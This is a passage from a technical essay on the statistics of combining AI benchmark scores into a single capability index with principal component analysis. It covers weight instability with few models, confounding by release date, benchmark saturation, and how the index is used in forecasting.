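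Capping the weights helps when a distinct skill still has too little weight after grouping. With a cap of 35% per dimension, the weights in the three-dimension example change from 39%, 39% and 22% to 35%, 35% and 30%. But a cap on single columns fails when the table contains near-copies. With three coding tests, each has only 29% of the weight, so none reaches the cap and C stays at 13%. The cap therefore has to apply to the whole group. If the coding tests were capped at 60% together, they would get 20% each and C would get 40%.

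Mazziotta and Pareto mention a constrained form of PCA that sets negative weights to zero. In the example with the speed score, A and B would then get 50% each. A faster model would no longer lose points, but it wouldn't gain any either, so speed would drop out of the index even though the forecaster never decided it was unimportant. If speed matters to the forecast, it needs a positive minimum weight.

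An index with caps or minimum weights is no longer PC1, and the forecaster sets those limits by judgement. The forecaster should publish the limits with the effective weights so that readers can see which capabilities the index mainly reflects.

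## How few models make the weights unstable

The last section's examples treated the correlations between dimensions as known, but a forecaster has to estimate them from the models in the score table. Many tables have fewer than a hundred models, and the weights from a small table can change a great deal depending on which models it happens to include.

### Two or three models

PCA can find at most *n* − 1 components among *n* models, however many dimensions the table has. With two models, PC1 accounts for 100% of the variance whatever the scores are, because any two points lie on a line.

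The AGI Score dimensions that Hendrycks and colleagues published for GPT-4 and GPT-5 show what happens to the weights.

| Dimension | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Standard deviation | Standardised scores | Normalised weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 0.5 | −1 and 1 | 14% |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 2 | −1 and 1 | 14% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 3 | −1 and 1 | 14% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 3.5 | −1 and 1 | 14% |
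| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 1 | −1 and 1 | 14% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | none |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 0 | undefined | none |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 2 | −1 and 1 | 14% |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 3 | −1 and 1 | 14% |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 | undefined | none |

With two models, the average is halfway between the scores and the standard deviation is half the difference, so the standardised scores are always −1 and 1. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 on all seven remaining dimensions, so the seven columns are identical. Every correlation is therefore 1, the first eigenvalue is 7, and each entry in the first eigenvector is 1/√7, or about 0.38. If GPT-5 had scored lower on working memory, that dimension's entry would have been −0.38.

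A third model allows a second component, but PC1's share is still almost meaningless. Even with random scores for three models on four dimensions, PC1 would account for about 72% of the variance on average.

### Ten models

An estimated correlation typically differs from the true value by about (1 − *r*²)/√*n*, its standard error. For a true correlation of 0.3 and ten models, that is 0.91/√10, or about 0.29.

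In the last section's example, the coding tests A and B had a correlation of 0.9, the memory test C had a correlation of 0.3 with each, and C's weight was 22%. The table shows the weights C would get if both of its estimated correlations were one standard error too low or too high. The assumption that both are wrong by the same amount is plausible because A and B give nearly the same scores.

| Models | Standard error | C's estimated correlation | C's weight |
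|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.01 to 0.59 | 1% to 30% |
| 30 | 0.17 | 0.13 to 0.47 | 12% to 27% |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.21 to 0.39 | 17% to 25% |

Two careful forecasters who each tested ten models could therefore publish weights of 1% and 30% for the same memory test, and about a third of estimates would fall outside that range. C would get a negative weight about one time in five, although its true correlations are positive.

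Adding models helps slowly. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of models, halving it takes four times as many.

### Why the gap between eigenvalues matters

How stable the weights are depends on the shape of the data as well as the number of models. In the introduction's plot, PC1 ran along the longest direction of a cloud of points. Adding or removing a few points barely turns that direction if the cloud is long and thin, but can turn it a long way if the cloud is nearly round. The first two eigenvalues are the variances along the cloud's longest and next longest directions, so PC1 is more stable when the gap between them is wide.

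Suppose a table has two coding tests and two memory tests. The two coding tests have a correlation of 0.8, as do the two memory tests, and each coding test has a correlation of 0.05 with each memory test. Each test's true weight is 25%, and the first two eigenvalues are 1.9 and 1.7. With 50 models, the standard error on a correlation of 0.8 is about 0.05, so the table could easily show 0.85 for the coding pair and 0.75 for the memory pair. PCA would then give the coding tests a combined weight of 62% and the memory tests 38%. The opposite errors would swap the two figures.

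If each coding test had a correlation of 0.3 with each memory test, the eigenvalues would be 2.4 and 1.2. The same errors would then give coding 52% of the weight and memory 48%.

Sinha and Buchanan (1995), in *Assessing the Stability of Principal Components Using Regression*, give a formula for this kind of error in large samples. The variance of PC1's turn towards the second component is about

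λ₁λ₂ / (*n*(λ₁ − λ₂)²)

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the first two eigenvalues and the angle is in radians. Taking the square root gives the typical size of the turn.

| Score table | Models | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue | Typical turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 10 | 2.07 | 0.83 | 19° |
| European proposal | 33 | 2.78 | 0.72 | 7° |
| Zhu's twelve benchmarks | 96 | 9.53 | 0.91 | 2° |
| The same eigenvalues as Zhu's | 10 | 9.53 | 0.91 | 6° |

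By this measure, ten models with Zhu's eigenvalues would give about as stable a PC1 as the European proposal's 33. The figures are rough, because the formula is for unstandardised PCA on independent, normally distributed scores. Sinha and Buchanan note that standardised PCA has no formula as simple as this one.

A 7° turn would move each of the European weights by about three percentage points. The largest (26.4%) and smallest (23.3%) differ by about the same amount, so the table gives little reason to prefer these weights to equal ones.

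The general result behind this is the Davis–Kahan theorem. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) explains that the theorem's limit on the error grows in proportion to the noise and shrinks as the gap between eigenvalues widens. *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (2014) gives a version that measures this gap using only the true eigenvalues. A forecaster has only the estimated eigenvalues, and the largest tends to be too high when there are few models relative to the number of dimensions. The gap estimated from a small table may therefore be wider than the true one.

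### Variants and sibling models

The formulas above treat every row as independent, but several reasoning settings of one model add much less information than the same number of separate models.

For families of *m* related rows, a rough formula for the equivalent number of independent models is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between relatives' scores on the same dimension. Take 30 rows made up of five models at six settings each. If ρ is 0.8, they are worth about seven independent models, and the standard error on a correlation of 0.3 is 0.34 instead of 0.17.

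Separately released models can also be closely related. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) lists 143 models descended from Qwen 2.5-7B, which other developers had trained further or merged with related models. PCA on those 143 would mostly show how further training changes Qwen 2.5-7B, which may differ from how capabilities vary across the industry.

The 33 models in the European table come from eight developers, and seven of the models are versions of Meta's Llama. Models from the same developer can still differ a lot, so the table contains more information than eight independent rows would, but probably less than 33 would.

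### How many models are enough

Guadagnoli and Velicer (1988) simulated populations with known components, drew samples of different sizes and compared the estimated components with the true ones. The total number of rows and the size of the loadings mattered most, and having more dimensions per component helped somewhat. The ratio of rows to dimensions was not an important factor, although many textbooks set a minimum for it.

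Guadagnoli (1984) found in an earlier simulation study, *The Relationship of Sample Size to the Stability of Component Patterns*, that samples matched the population well in every condition when the loadings were 0.80. Loadings of 0.60 needed at least 150 rows, and loadings of 0.40 with few dimensions per component needed 300 to 400.

The European benchmarks have encouragingly high loadings, between 0.78 and 0.88. The memory test C has a loading of only 0.53, so by these thresholds it would need more than 150 models. The dimensions that correlate least with the rest need the most data, and their weights are also the most open to dispute.

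These thresholds may be too lenient for a forecaster. The 1984 study judged samples partly by whether they identified the dimensions with large loadings, and a sample can do that even when its weights are several points off. The forecaster also has to estimate the loadings from the same small table.

In Sinha and Buchanan's simulations, more dimensions made components less stable, which seems to contradict Guadagnoli and Velicer. Sinha and Buchanan measured stability by the average cosine of the angle between the estimated and true components, where 1 means perfect agreement.

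| Rows | 7 dimensions | 13 dimensions | 27 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| 200 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The difference probably comes from how the two studies created their data. Sinha and Buchanan drew the eigenvalues at random, so adding dimensions made them closer together. In Guadagnoli and Velicer's design, extra dimensions with large loadings on the same component would widen the gap between eigenvalues. The table's figures are also averages over many components, and PC1 from strongly correlated AI scores should be much more stable than those averages.

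Comrey and Lee's scale, quoted by the CBU statistics Wiki, is a cruder guide. It rates 50 rows as very poor, 100 as poor, 200 as fair and 300 as good. By that standard, both the European table and Zhu's are poor or worse. The scale is too pessimistic for PC1 when correlations are high, but its caution is reasonable for smaller components. Zhu ran a three-factor analysis of 96 configurations, adjusted for release dates, and found that τ²-Bench's loading on the main economic factor could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.78. For GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, the range was 0.44 to 0.99.

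### Krakauer's four eras

Krakauer reads the results from his four eras, which contain 3, 8, 7 and 4 models, as evidence that models became more specialised.

He checked the results with a permutation analysis, a form of parallel analysis that shuffles each benchmark's real scores among the models instead of generating random numbers. Shuffling breaks any relation between the benchmarks but keeps each one's spread. He did this 10,000 times to set the thresholds, which are again 95th percentiles. The figures for the four-benchmark tables are:

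| Models | First eigenvalue | Threshold | Second eigenvalue | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eras (22) | 3.73 | 1.81 | 0.16 | 1.30 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 (8) | 3.66 | 2.44 | 0.24 | 1.48 |
| April to September 2024 (7) | 3.21 | 2.56 | 0.42 | 1.51 |

The first component is clearly real in both of the eras he tested, and the second doesn't pass the test in either. But the analysis tests for a main component within each era, so it can't show whether that component weakened between eras. The average correlation fell from 0.90 with eight models to 0.73 with seven. That drop is roughly 1.2 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a change at least that large about one time in four.

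Krakauer did not report a permutation analysis for the first era, and he considers the last era's four models too few for one. In the first era, PC1 explained 79% of the variance, but random numbers for three models and four benchmarks would reach that more than a quarter of the time. The average correlation of 0.72 is better evidence, since random numbers would reach it only about 3% of the time.

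The permutation analysis also confirms that the eigenvalues in his main table are inflated. The second eigenvalues for the two middle eras are 0.28 and 0.49 in that table, but 0.24 and 0.42 in the permutation analysis of the same data. Allowing for rounding, the ratios match *n*/(*n* − 1), which is 8/7 for the first pair and 7/6 for the second. This supports the corrected value of 0.83 for the first era.

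For the last era, the same correction reduces the second eigenvalue from 1.88 to 1.41. The uncorrected figure was impossible on the correct scale, because PC1's 64% share leaves only 1.44 for all the other components. The corrected value is still above 1 but below the 1.51 threshold for seven models, and the threshold would probably be higher for four. Krakauer calls the second factor in this era suggestive and says confirming it would take more data.

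His weights for all eras together are also less certain than they look. Removing one of the 19 models with five scores rotated PC1 by only 1.9° on average, but removing one model changes the table much less than drawing a new set of 19 would. The jackknife, a standard way to estimate a standard error from such tests, adds up the squared rotations and gives about 9°, or about three percentage points on each weight. All five weights are within about half a point of 20%, so the data give no reason to depart from equal weights.

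### The European robustness tests

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested their index by changing the score table and comparing the new ranking of models with the original. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if every pair of models stays in the same order and 0 if half the pairs swap. When they removed models, they repeated the test on 100 random selections and averaged the results.

| Change to the table | Kendall correlation with the original ranking |
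|---|---|
| Add random noise of about 2.5 points to the scores | 0.97 |
| Add random noise of about 5 points | 0.91 |
| Remove one benchmark | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Remove two benchmarks | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| Remove 10 of the 33 models | 0.99 |
| Remove 20 models | 0.98 |
| Remove 30 models | 0.81 |

An average of 0.81 means that about 91% of pairs stay in the same order, even when only three models determine the weights. Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, although they call the tests preliminary. They do not report how much the weights changed.

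A stable ranking is weak evidence of stable weights. Removing HumanEval cuts its weight from 23% to zero, yet the Kendall correlation is still 0.93. If removing a benchmark changes the ranking so little, smaller errors in its weight cannot be detected from the ranking. The ranking changes little because the benchmarks are positively correlated and the table includes both very weak and very strong models.

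With three models, the weights can even have the wrong sign. Suppose the random selection left only Gemini 1.0 Pro, Llama 3 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. These are their scores and the resulting eigenvector entries:

| | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 46.7% | 50.0% | 27.1% | 63.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 61.0% | 36.9% | 25.5% | 77.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62.9% | 34.3% | 46.8% | 86.0% |
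| **PC1 entry** | **0.52** | **−0.53** | **0.40** | **0.54** |

Gemini is the best of the three on GPQA and the worst or nearly the worst on everything else, so PCA gives GPQA a negative weight. A model that improves at graduate-level science would fall on this index, and GPT-4o would rank above o1-preview. PC1 explains 86% of the variance here, compared with 69% for all 33 models, so checking that share would not reveal the problem. This selection is deliberately unfavourable, but an average over 100 selections can hide cases like it.

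Errors in the weights can distort a trend even when they leave the ranking intact, because a trend depends on the distances between models. Suppose a new model beats its predecessor by two standard deviations on A and B and by 0.2 on C. If C's weight is 1%, the index rises by 1.98. If C's weight is 30%, it rises by 1.46. The new model ranks above its predecessor either way, but the index with the 1% weight shows progress about a third faster.

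### Bootstrapping by family

The bootstrap estimates sampling error by resampling the score table many times. Sinha and Buchanan cite a 1983 study by Diaconis and Efron that used it to measure the uncertainty in individual eigenvector entries. For AI models, a forecaster should resample whole families, because resampling single rows would treat close relatives as independent evidence:

1. Group the rows into families, such as all settings and descendants of one base model.
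2. Draw families at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original table. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Standardise the new table, run PCA, fix the sign and normalise the weights.
4. Repeat this about 2,000 times.
5. For each dimension, report the range that contains the middle 95% of its weights.

If models from one developer resemble each other closely, the forecaster can repeat the procedure, treating each developer's models as one family. A much wider range would mean the weights depend heavily on a few companies.

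Zhu ran a similar check on the test of how well several factors predict economic benchmarks. The estimated gain over a plain average was 0.037 when Zhu resampled configurations and 0.038 with one row per base model. The agreement is reassuring, but the second table had only seven fewer rows than the first.

The bootstrap can't give reliable ranges for the weights when the table has very few models. With three models, there are 27 equally likely draws. In 18 of them, only two distinct models appear, so every dimension on which they differ gets a weight of the same size. In another three, the same model appears three times, and PCA is impossible. The resulting ranges would mostly reflect the two-model draws. Even with the eight developers in the European table, the ranges would be rough.

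### Shrinking the weights or setting them equal

If the ranges are wide, the forecaster can move the weights part of the way towards equality, which statisticians call shrinkage:

New weight = equal weight + *c* × (PCA weight − equal weight)

Here *c* is between 0 and 1. A value of 1 keeps the PCA weights, and 0 makes them all equal. *James-Stein estimation of the first principal component* (Shkolnik, 2021) derives a value of *c* by comparing the estimated noise in the PC1 entries with how much the entries differ. Noisier entries give a smaller *c*. The paper proves that this reduces the error when the number of dimensions is very large, even with only two observations.

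Most AI score tables have too few dimensions for his exact formula, but a forecaster can apply the same idea with the bootstrap. A rough rule is to divide the average sampling variance of the weights by the variance between the weights, subtract the result from 1, and use zero if the answer is negative. If the PCA weights for A, B and C come out at 39%, 39% and 22%, the rule gives:

| Models | Standard error of C's weight | *c* | C's new weight |
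|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 points | 0 | 33% |
| 30 | 7 points | 0.6 | 27% |
| 100 | 4 points | 0.9 | 23% |

With ten models, the differences between the PCA weights are smaller than their likely errors, so the rule discards them entirely.

Equal weights still double count benchmarks that are near-copies of each other, so the forecaster should group those benchmarks first or choose a target that gives each group a fair share of the weight. In *Augmented James-Stein estimation for leading eigenvectors and eigenspaces in high dimensions*, Seong, Hong and Jung (2026) allow other targets, including weights learned from an earlier dataset. They prove that their method beats PCA if the target contains useful information and gives nearly the same result as PCA if it doesn't. The proof assumes many models and many benchmarks, so it offers limited reassurance for a table with 30 models and ten benchmarks.

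With about ten independent models or fewer, it is usually better not to estimate weights. The same applies to a larger table if every dimension's bootstrap range includes the equal weight. The forecaster can then use equal weights, or weights based on what the forecast is about, and state that they were chosen rather than estimated. Chosen weights can still be wrong, but they do not depend on which models are in the table.

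## Release dates, saturated tests and weights that change over time

A forecaster with too few models can add older ones to the score table. This makes the weights more stable, but it also spreads the table over more years. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so two unrelated skills can look closely related just because both improved over time.

### Two unrelated skills that rise together

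Suppose a developer releases one model a year, and the models' coding and hearing scores each rise by an average of 10 points a year. The last two columns show how far each score lies above or below that trend.

| Year | Coding | Hearing | Coding, minus trend | Hearing, minus trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 38 | 25 | +8 | −5 |
| 2023 | 36 | 50 | −4 | +10 |
| 2024 | 42 | 50 | −8 | 0 |
| 2025 | 56 | 50 | −4 | −10 |
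| 2026 | 78 | 75 | +8 | +5 |

The coding and hearing scores have a correlation of 0.81, and PC1 explains 90% of the variance. But their deviations from the trend have a correlation of exactly zero, so a model that is unusually good at coding for its year is no more likely than other models from that year to be good at hearing. PC1 looks like general ability here, although the two scores are correlated only because both rise over time.

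When release date is the only link between two benchmarks, their correlation is the product of their correlations with the date. In Krakauer's table, the date explains between 47% and 72% of the variance in each of the five core benchmarks. If it explained 60% for every benchmark and nothing else connected them, each pair would have a correlation of 0.6. PC1 would then have an eigenvalue of 3.4 and account for 68% of the variance.

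An eigenvalue of 3.4 would pass parallel analysis, since Krakauer's threshold for 19 models and five benchmarks is 2.06. But the test compares the data with random numbers that have no trend, so passing it can show that the dimensions have something in common, which may be just a trend across release dates.

The trend can also set the weights. Suppose coding and mathematics scores each have a correlation of 0.9 with release date, memory scores have a correlation of 0.3 with it, and nothing else links the three. PCA gives them 39%, 39% and 22% of the weight. The earlier example with two similar coding tests and a memory test gave the same weights, but here they reflect only how steadily each score has risen.

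### Spurious components

Economists face the same problem with series such as prices and employment, which drift over long periods. Onatski and Wang (2021) proved in *Spurious Factor Analysis* that when PCA is applied to large sets of drifting series with no common factors, a few components still account for nearly all the variation. The scree plot and standard statistical criteria then wrongly suggest that a few factors drive the data.

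The simplest drifting series is a random walk, in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step. *Spurious Factors in Data with Local-to-Unit Roots* (Onatski and Wang, 2024) explains that the eigenvalues for many unrelated random walks are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. These add up to π²/6, so PC1's share of the variance is 6/π², or 61%. Smoother series give even higher shares. *Detecting Spurious Factor Models* (He and Zhang, 2023) calculates a share of 96% when the steps themselves follow a random walk.

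In 2009 the economist Harald Uhlig simulated unrelated series that drifted about as much as 245 real economic series. The principal components of the simulated data explained so similar a share of the variance to those of the real data that he first suspected a mistake in his code.

These percentages don't apply directly to AI. The rows of a score table are separate models, not successive values of one series, and weak models keep appearing alongside strong ones. AI scores also mostly rise, whereas random walks can go either way. A spurious component in AI data therefore has all positive weights, as a real general ability would, which makes it harder to recognise.

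Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own benchmark correlations, which have a median of 0.73. Two benchmarks tend to correlate more strongly when both cover models from a wide range of release dates. METR's Time Horizons covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models from December 2024 onwards, so its rankings can differ more from those of other benchmarks.

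The same caution applies to the medians within and between categories given earlier. Epoch AI's newsletter reports them the other way round, at 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them. Part of the gap between the two medians could come from which benchmarks happen to cover the same years.

### Removing the date or the size of the model

Zhu measured how much of the first factor reflects release dates in the table of 96 model configurations. The method, called date adjustment, has three steps:

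1. Fit a straight line that predicts each benchmark's standardised scores from release date.
2. Subtract the predictions and standardise what is left.
3. Run the factor analysis again on these remainders.

After adjusting for release date, the first factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common dropped from 74.5% to 59.6%. The factor is therefore related to release date, but it isn't only a shared trend, because its share would then have collapsed. Before the adjustment, release date explained about half of the variance in the factor's scores (R² = 0.505).

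The size of the drop is very uncertain. Zhu's 95% interval runs from −5.3 to +32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no drop or with one twice the estimate. With one row per base model, the drop was 24.1 points. On 58 models with known training compute, the drop was 16.5 points after adjusting for date alone and 9.3 after adjusting for both date and compute. Zhu suggests that date and compute overlap because later models are also larger.

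In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns made a similar adjustment for the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Parameter count explained 12% to 52% of the variance in scores on each of the 19 tasks. After he removed its effect, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few correlations became slightly negative. This adjustment is hard to apply to today's leading models because most developers don't publish parameter counts.

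| Scores | Adjusted for | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, 96 configurations | Release date | First factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Zhu, 89 base models | Release date | First factor's share of common variance | 90.2% | 66.1% |
| Krakauer, five benchmarks | Release date | PC1's share of total variance | 90% | 77% |
| Krakauer, four benchmarks | Release date | PC1's share of total variance | 93% | 81% |
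| Kearns, 19 tasks | Model size | Average correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |

The studies use different measures, so the sizes of their drops can't be compared. But in every row, much of the shared pattern remains. Krakauer's five benchmarks still have an average correlation of 0.71 after the adjustment, and PC1 still passes parallel analysis. Models that score well on one benchmark for their release date therefore tend to score well on others.

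Adjusting scores for release date can remove too little or too much. Benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped curve over time, so subtracting a straight line leaves part of that curve in every column of scores. If a real general ability has grown, the adjustment also removes the correlations that its growth produced.

### When to keep the trend

The trend has two reasonable interpretations. The first is that it is the progress a forecaster wants to measure, so removing it would leave nothing to extrapolate. Zhu accepts this point and notes that later models have newer data, algorithms and training methods, so the part of the scores that changes with release date "contains real progress". The second is that the trend is a nuisance that hides how capabilities relate among models of the same period.

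Someone choosing between current models should take the second view. Zhu points out that a leaderboard of models released months apart ranks them largely on a factor that tracks release date. Zhu grouped 409 configurations by their factor scores and found an older, weaker group (median release September 2025) and a newer, stronger one (March 2026). Comparing only models released within the same few months avoids this problem.

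The second view also suits a forecaster who wants to know whether progress in coding will lead to progress in memory. A high correlation across several years is weak evidence that it will, because separate efforts could have happened to succeed over the same period. A high correlation among models released at the same time is better evidence, although it could still reflect differences in developers' overall spending.

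An overall index must keep the trend over time if it is used to forecast when it will reach some level, but its weights needn't come from that trend. PCA on unadjusted scores favours dimensions that rose steadily in the past. An index with those weights tends to follow a smoother line than capability as a whole, which can make a forecaster overconfident. It is safer to compute the weights from date-adjusted scores and apply them to the original scores. The index then still rises as models improve, and the weights reflect how the dimensions relate at a given date.

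In *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables*, Hamilton, Ma and Xi (2022) describe a comparable method from economics, which computes the weights from changes in each series and applies them to the detrended series. Their own method predicts each series from its past values and runs PCA on the prediction errors. It works well when predicting two years ahead with 50 years of data. AI has far less history, and they recommend shorter horizons for short series because long horizons bring back spurious components.

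Onatski and Wang advise always comparing the results for the scores themselves with the results for changes in the scores. For AI, a change could be the difference between a model's scores and those of its predecessor from the same developer, divided by the months between their releases. Without that division, long gaps between releases would produce large gains on every test, and the shared trend would return. If the two sets of weights differ greatly, the forecaster should report both.

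### What saturation does to a weight

The spread of a test's scores also changes over time. Krakauer uses the standard deviation of a benchmark's scores among models from about the same date to measure how well it separates them. This figure shrinks towards zero as the test saturates. Zhu cites a 2026 study by Akhtar and colleagues in which nearly half of sixty benchmarks were saturated, and older ones were saturated more often.

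Standardising rescales the remaining differences between models to a standard deviation of 1, whether they reflect ability or luck. For example, if four tests have a correlation of 0.8 between every pair, each gets 25% of the weight. One of these tests has 200 questions. Models average 70% on it, the real differences between them have a standard deviation of 10 points, and chance adds about 3 points of error. A few years later, models average 98%, and the standard deviation of the real differences has shrunk to 1 point and the error to about 1 point.

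If the forecaster recomputes the weights from recent models only, luck accounts for half the variance in the saturated test's scores. The test's correlation with each of the other tests drops to about 0.6, but its weight only falls from 25% to 22%. Because its scores are bunched together, each percentage point on the test moves the index more than six times as much as it did before. A leading model's position could change if it got two more questions right by luck.

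If the table still includes old models, their low scores keep the saturated test's standard deviation large and its correlations high, so the test keeps its full weight. But the newest models have almost nothing left to gain on it, so the index rises more slowly even as they improve. A forecaster could mistake this for a slowdown in AI progress.

Variance across the whole table is therefore a poor guide to whether a test is still useful. *The Price of Intelligence* applies a better rule. It keeps only benchmarks that have at least ten scores from models on each side of 1 July 2024, and on which the later models' scores have a standard deviation of at least 10 percentage points. The first condition ensures the benchmark connects old models with new ones, and the second excludes tests that no longer separate recent models. Ten benchmarks met both conditions.

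Saturation can also create a second component when tests differ in difficulty. In the earlier example of one capability measured by two tests, the easy test neared its ceiling just as scores on the hard one began to rise. If the five models were released in order of ability, their scores on the second component would be −0.57, 0.19, 0.77, 0.19 and −0.57, with the oldest and newest models at one end and the middle one at the other.

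Onatski and Wang found the same kind of arch in the second component of unrelated random walks. An arch in the second component of test scores may come from the timing and difficulty of the tests, not from a separate capability. A forecaster should therefore plot each component against release date before naming it.

Converting the scores to logits can help, but its effect varies. In Zhu's table it raised the first factor's share, which suggests that floors and ceilings had created some of the apparent structure beyond that factor. In Kearns's analysis it lowered the largest factor's share of the common variance from 72% to 41% and raised the second-largest's from 16% to 37%. Before the conversion, the second factor had its strongest loadings on some of the harder tasks. Adding model size to the logit version barely changed the shares, so the conversion mattered more than the adjustment for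 size.

### Krakauer's falling share

Even without saturation, the relations between capabilities may change as developers adopt new methods. Over the last three of Krakauer's periods, PC1's share of the variance on four benchmarks fell from 92% to 80%, then to 64%, although the last figure comes from only four models. The final drop coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

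He concludes that developers once improved all capabilities together by training larger models on more data, and later began to specialise. If so, a single index should describe new models less well than old ones.

The correlations could also have fallen because the models differed less in ability. Suppose a general ability accounts for 90% of the variance on every test, so each pair of tests has a correlation of 0.90. If the variance of that ability among the models shrinks to a third and nothing else changes, the correlation falls to 0.75. If it shrinks to a twelfth, the correlation falls to 0.43. Krakauer's average correlations for the three periods were 0.90, 0.73 and 0.43.

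His data make this explanation plausible. On his five-benchmark index, which runs from 0 to 100, the 2023 models Llama 2 70B Chat and GPT-4 score 0 and 58, while the reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 both score 100. Tests that spread recent models out more would help to show whether the models specialised or just bunched together near the top.

Pooling the periods hides the fall in PC1's share. When Krakauer added models to a single table in order of release, the share never dropped below 90% and ended at 93.3%, because the large differences between early and late models outweighed the smaller differences among recent ones. A forecaster who keeps adding models to one table could miss a change in how capabilities relate, so it also helps to run PCA on the most recent models alone.

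### Fixed, rolling and chained indices

If tests saturate and correlations change, the forecaster has to decide whether to update the index. There are three main options:

- **Fixed:** compute the weights, averages and standard deviations once and apply them to every later model.
- **Rolling:** recompute them regularly from recent models, such as those of the past two years.
- **Chained:** recompute them, then rescale the new index to agree with the old one for models that appear in both.

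To see the difference, suppose two new models, F and G, replace A and B among the introduction's five invented models. The chained index below uses C and E as anchors, so it gives them the same values as the fixed index does.

| Model | Coding | Reading | Fixed | Rolling | Chained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 50 | 66 | 0 | −2.12 | 0 |
| D | 70 | 72 | 1.43 | −0.63 | 1.18 |
| E | 90 | 70 | 1.62 | −0.07 | 1.62 |
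| F | 90 | 80 | 3.17 | 1.09 | 2.54 |
| G | 100 | 82 | 3.73 | 1.72 | 3.04 |

With the rolling index, model E falls from 1.62 to −0.07, although its abilities and scores haven't changed. Anyone who joined old and new values into one series would see a sudden drop. The distances between models change too. E's lead over D grows from 0.19 to 0.56, because coding scores are less spread out in the new table and reading scores are more spread out. The normalised weights are 50% each in both tables.

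Chaining corrects the level of the index, but D's score still falls from 1.43 to 1.18. The gain from E to G is 2.11 on the fixed index and 1.42 on the chained one, so the measured progress from the new models is about a third smaller with chaining.

With three or more dimensions, re-estimation can also change the weights and reverse a ranking. Suppose model X is one standard deviation above average on coding and mathematics and one below on memory, while model Y is 0.4 standard deviations above average on all three. With weights of 39%, 39% and 22%, X scores 0.56 and Y scores 0.40. If new data make the weights equal, X falls to 0.33 and Y stays at 0.40.

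Published indices have the same problem even when they don't use PCA. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* found that Artificial Analysis's index has had three named versions since 2024, and that the firm has also changed the scale at least five times without changing the name. When the same models were scored before and after a change, the median ratios of new to old scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.88. At those ratios, a model that scored 50 before a change would score between 28 and 44 after it.

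The paper links the periods by treating each version of each benchmark as a separate test. GPT-4o, from May 2024, helps put old and new tests on one scale because it has scores on 17 tests that date from 2024 to 2026. The paper sets GPT-4o's capability at zero in every calculation. Its method also gives a saturated benchmark less weight when estimating the capability of the strongest models, which is impossible with a single list of PCA weights.

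The Epoch Capabilities Index works similarly, combining 41 benchmarks and using models with scores on several of them to estimate how hard each one is. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, on its medium setting, at 150. Epoch AI says it refits the whole index as new results arrive, so other models' scores may shift slightly even when their own data haven't changed.

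Small changes like these can matter more for a trend than for a ranking. Zhu reports that removing benchmarks with suspected contamination (test questions that leaked into training data) from the index in *The Price of Intelligence* barely changed the ranking of models, with a correlation of 0.998. But it changed the price trend by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6.

A fixed index suits a forecast over a year or two if its tests are not yet close to saturation. A longer forecast needs chaining, because the original tests will saturate, and it should use many anchor models so that one unusual model cannot distort the scale. Rolling weights are best for describing the current market, and a forecaster should not fit a trend to scores that use them. With any of these indexes, a forecaster who predicts that "the index will reach 5 by 2028" needs to state the version and its anchors,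 because otherwise a later update could make the prediction come true without any change in AI.

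## Forecasting with the index and testing the forecast

A forecaster can extend the trend of a fixed index, but most readers learn very little from a forecast that the index will reach 2.8. Forecasters therefore usually convert the predicted index into a score on a familiar benchmark. Both steps add error, and a close fit to old data doesn't show how much, so the forecaster has to test the method on models that weren't used to fit it.

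### From a date to a benchmark score

The usual method joins a straight line to an S-curve:

- **The line:** index = *a* + *b* × time
- **The S-curve:** benchmark score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*c* + *d* × index))

Past models' release dates and index values give *a* and *b*. Models that have both an index value and a score on the target benchmark give *c* and *d*. The line can use the logarithm of training compute instead of time.

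Suppose the best model's index is 1.0 today and rises by 0.8 a year, while *c* is −2 and *d* is 1.5. In two years the index will be 2.6, so *c* + *d* × index will be 1.9 and the predicted score will be 87%. The forecaster can also work backwards to find when the score will reach 90%. The logit of 90% is 2.20, which corresponds to an index of 2.80, and the index will reach that value in 2.2 years.

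An error in the index changes the predicted score most in the middle of the S-curve. If the index is off by 0.3 in either direction, a predicted score of 87% becomes 81% or 91%, while a predicted score of 50% becomes 39% or 61%. Predictions of when a model will reach a given score are less reliable near the top of the curve. In this example, reaching 99% takes 4.2 years, two years longer than reaching 90%, and a few questions with wrong answer keys could make it impossible.

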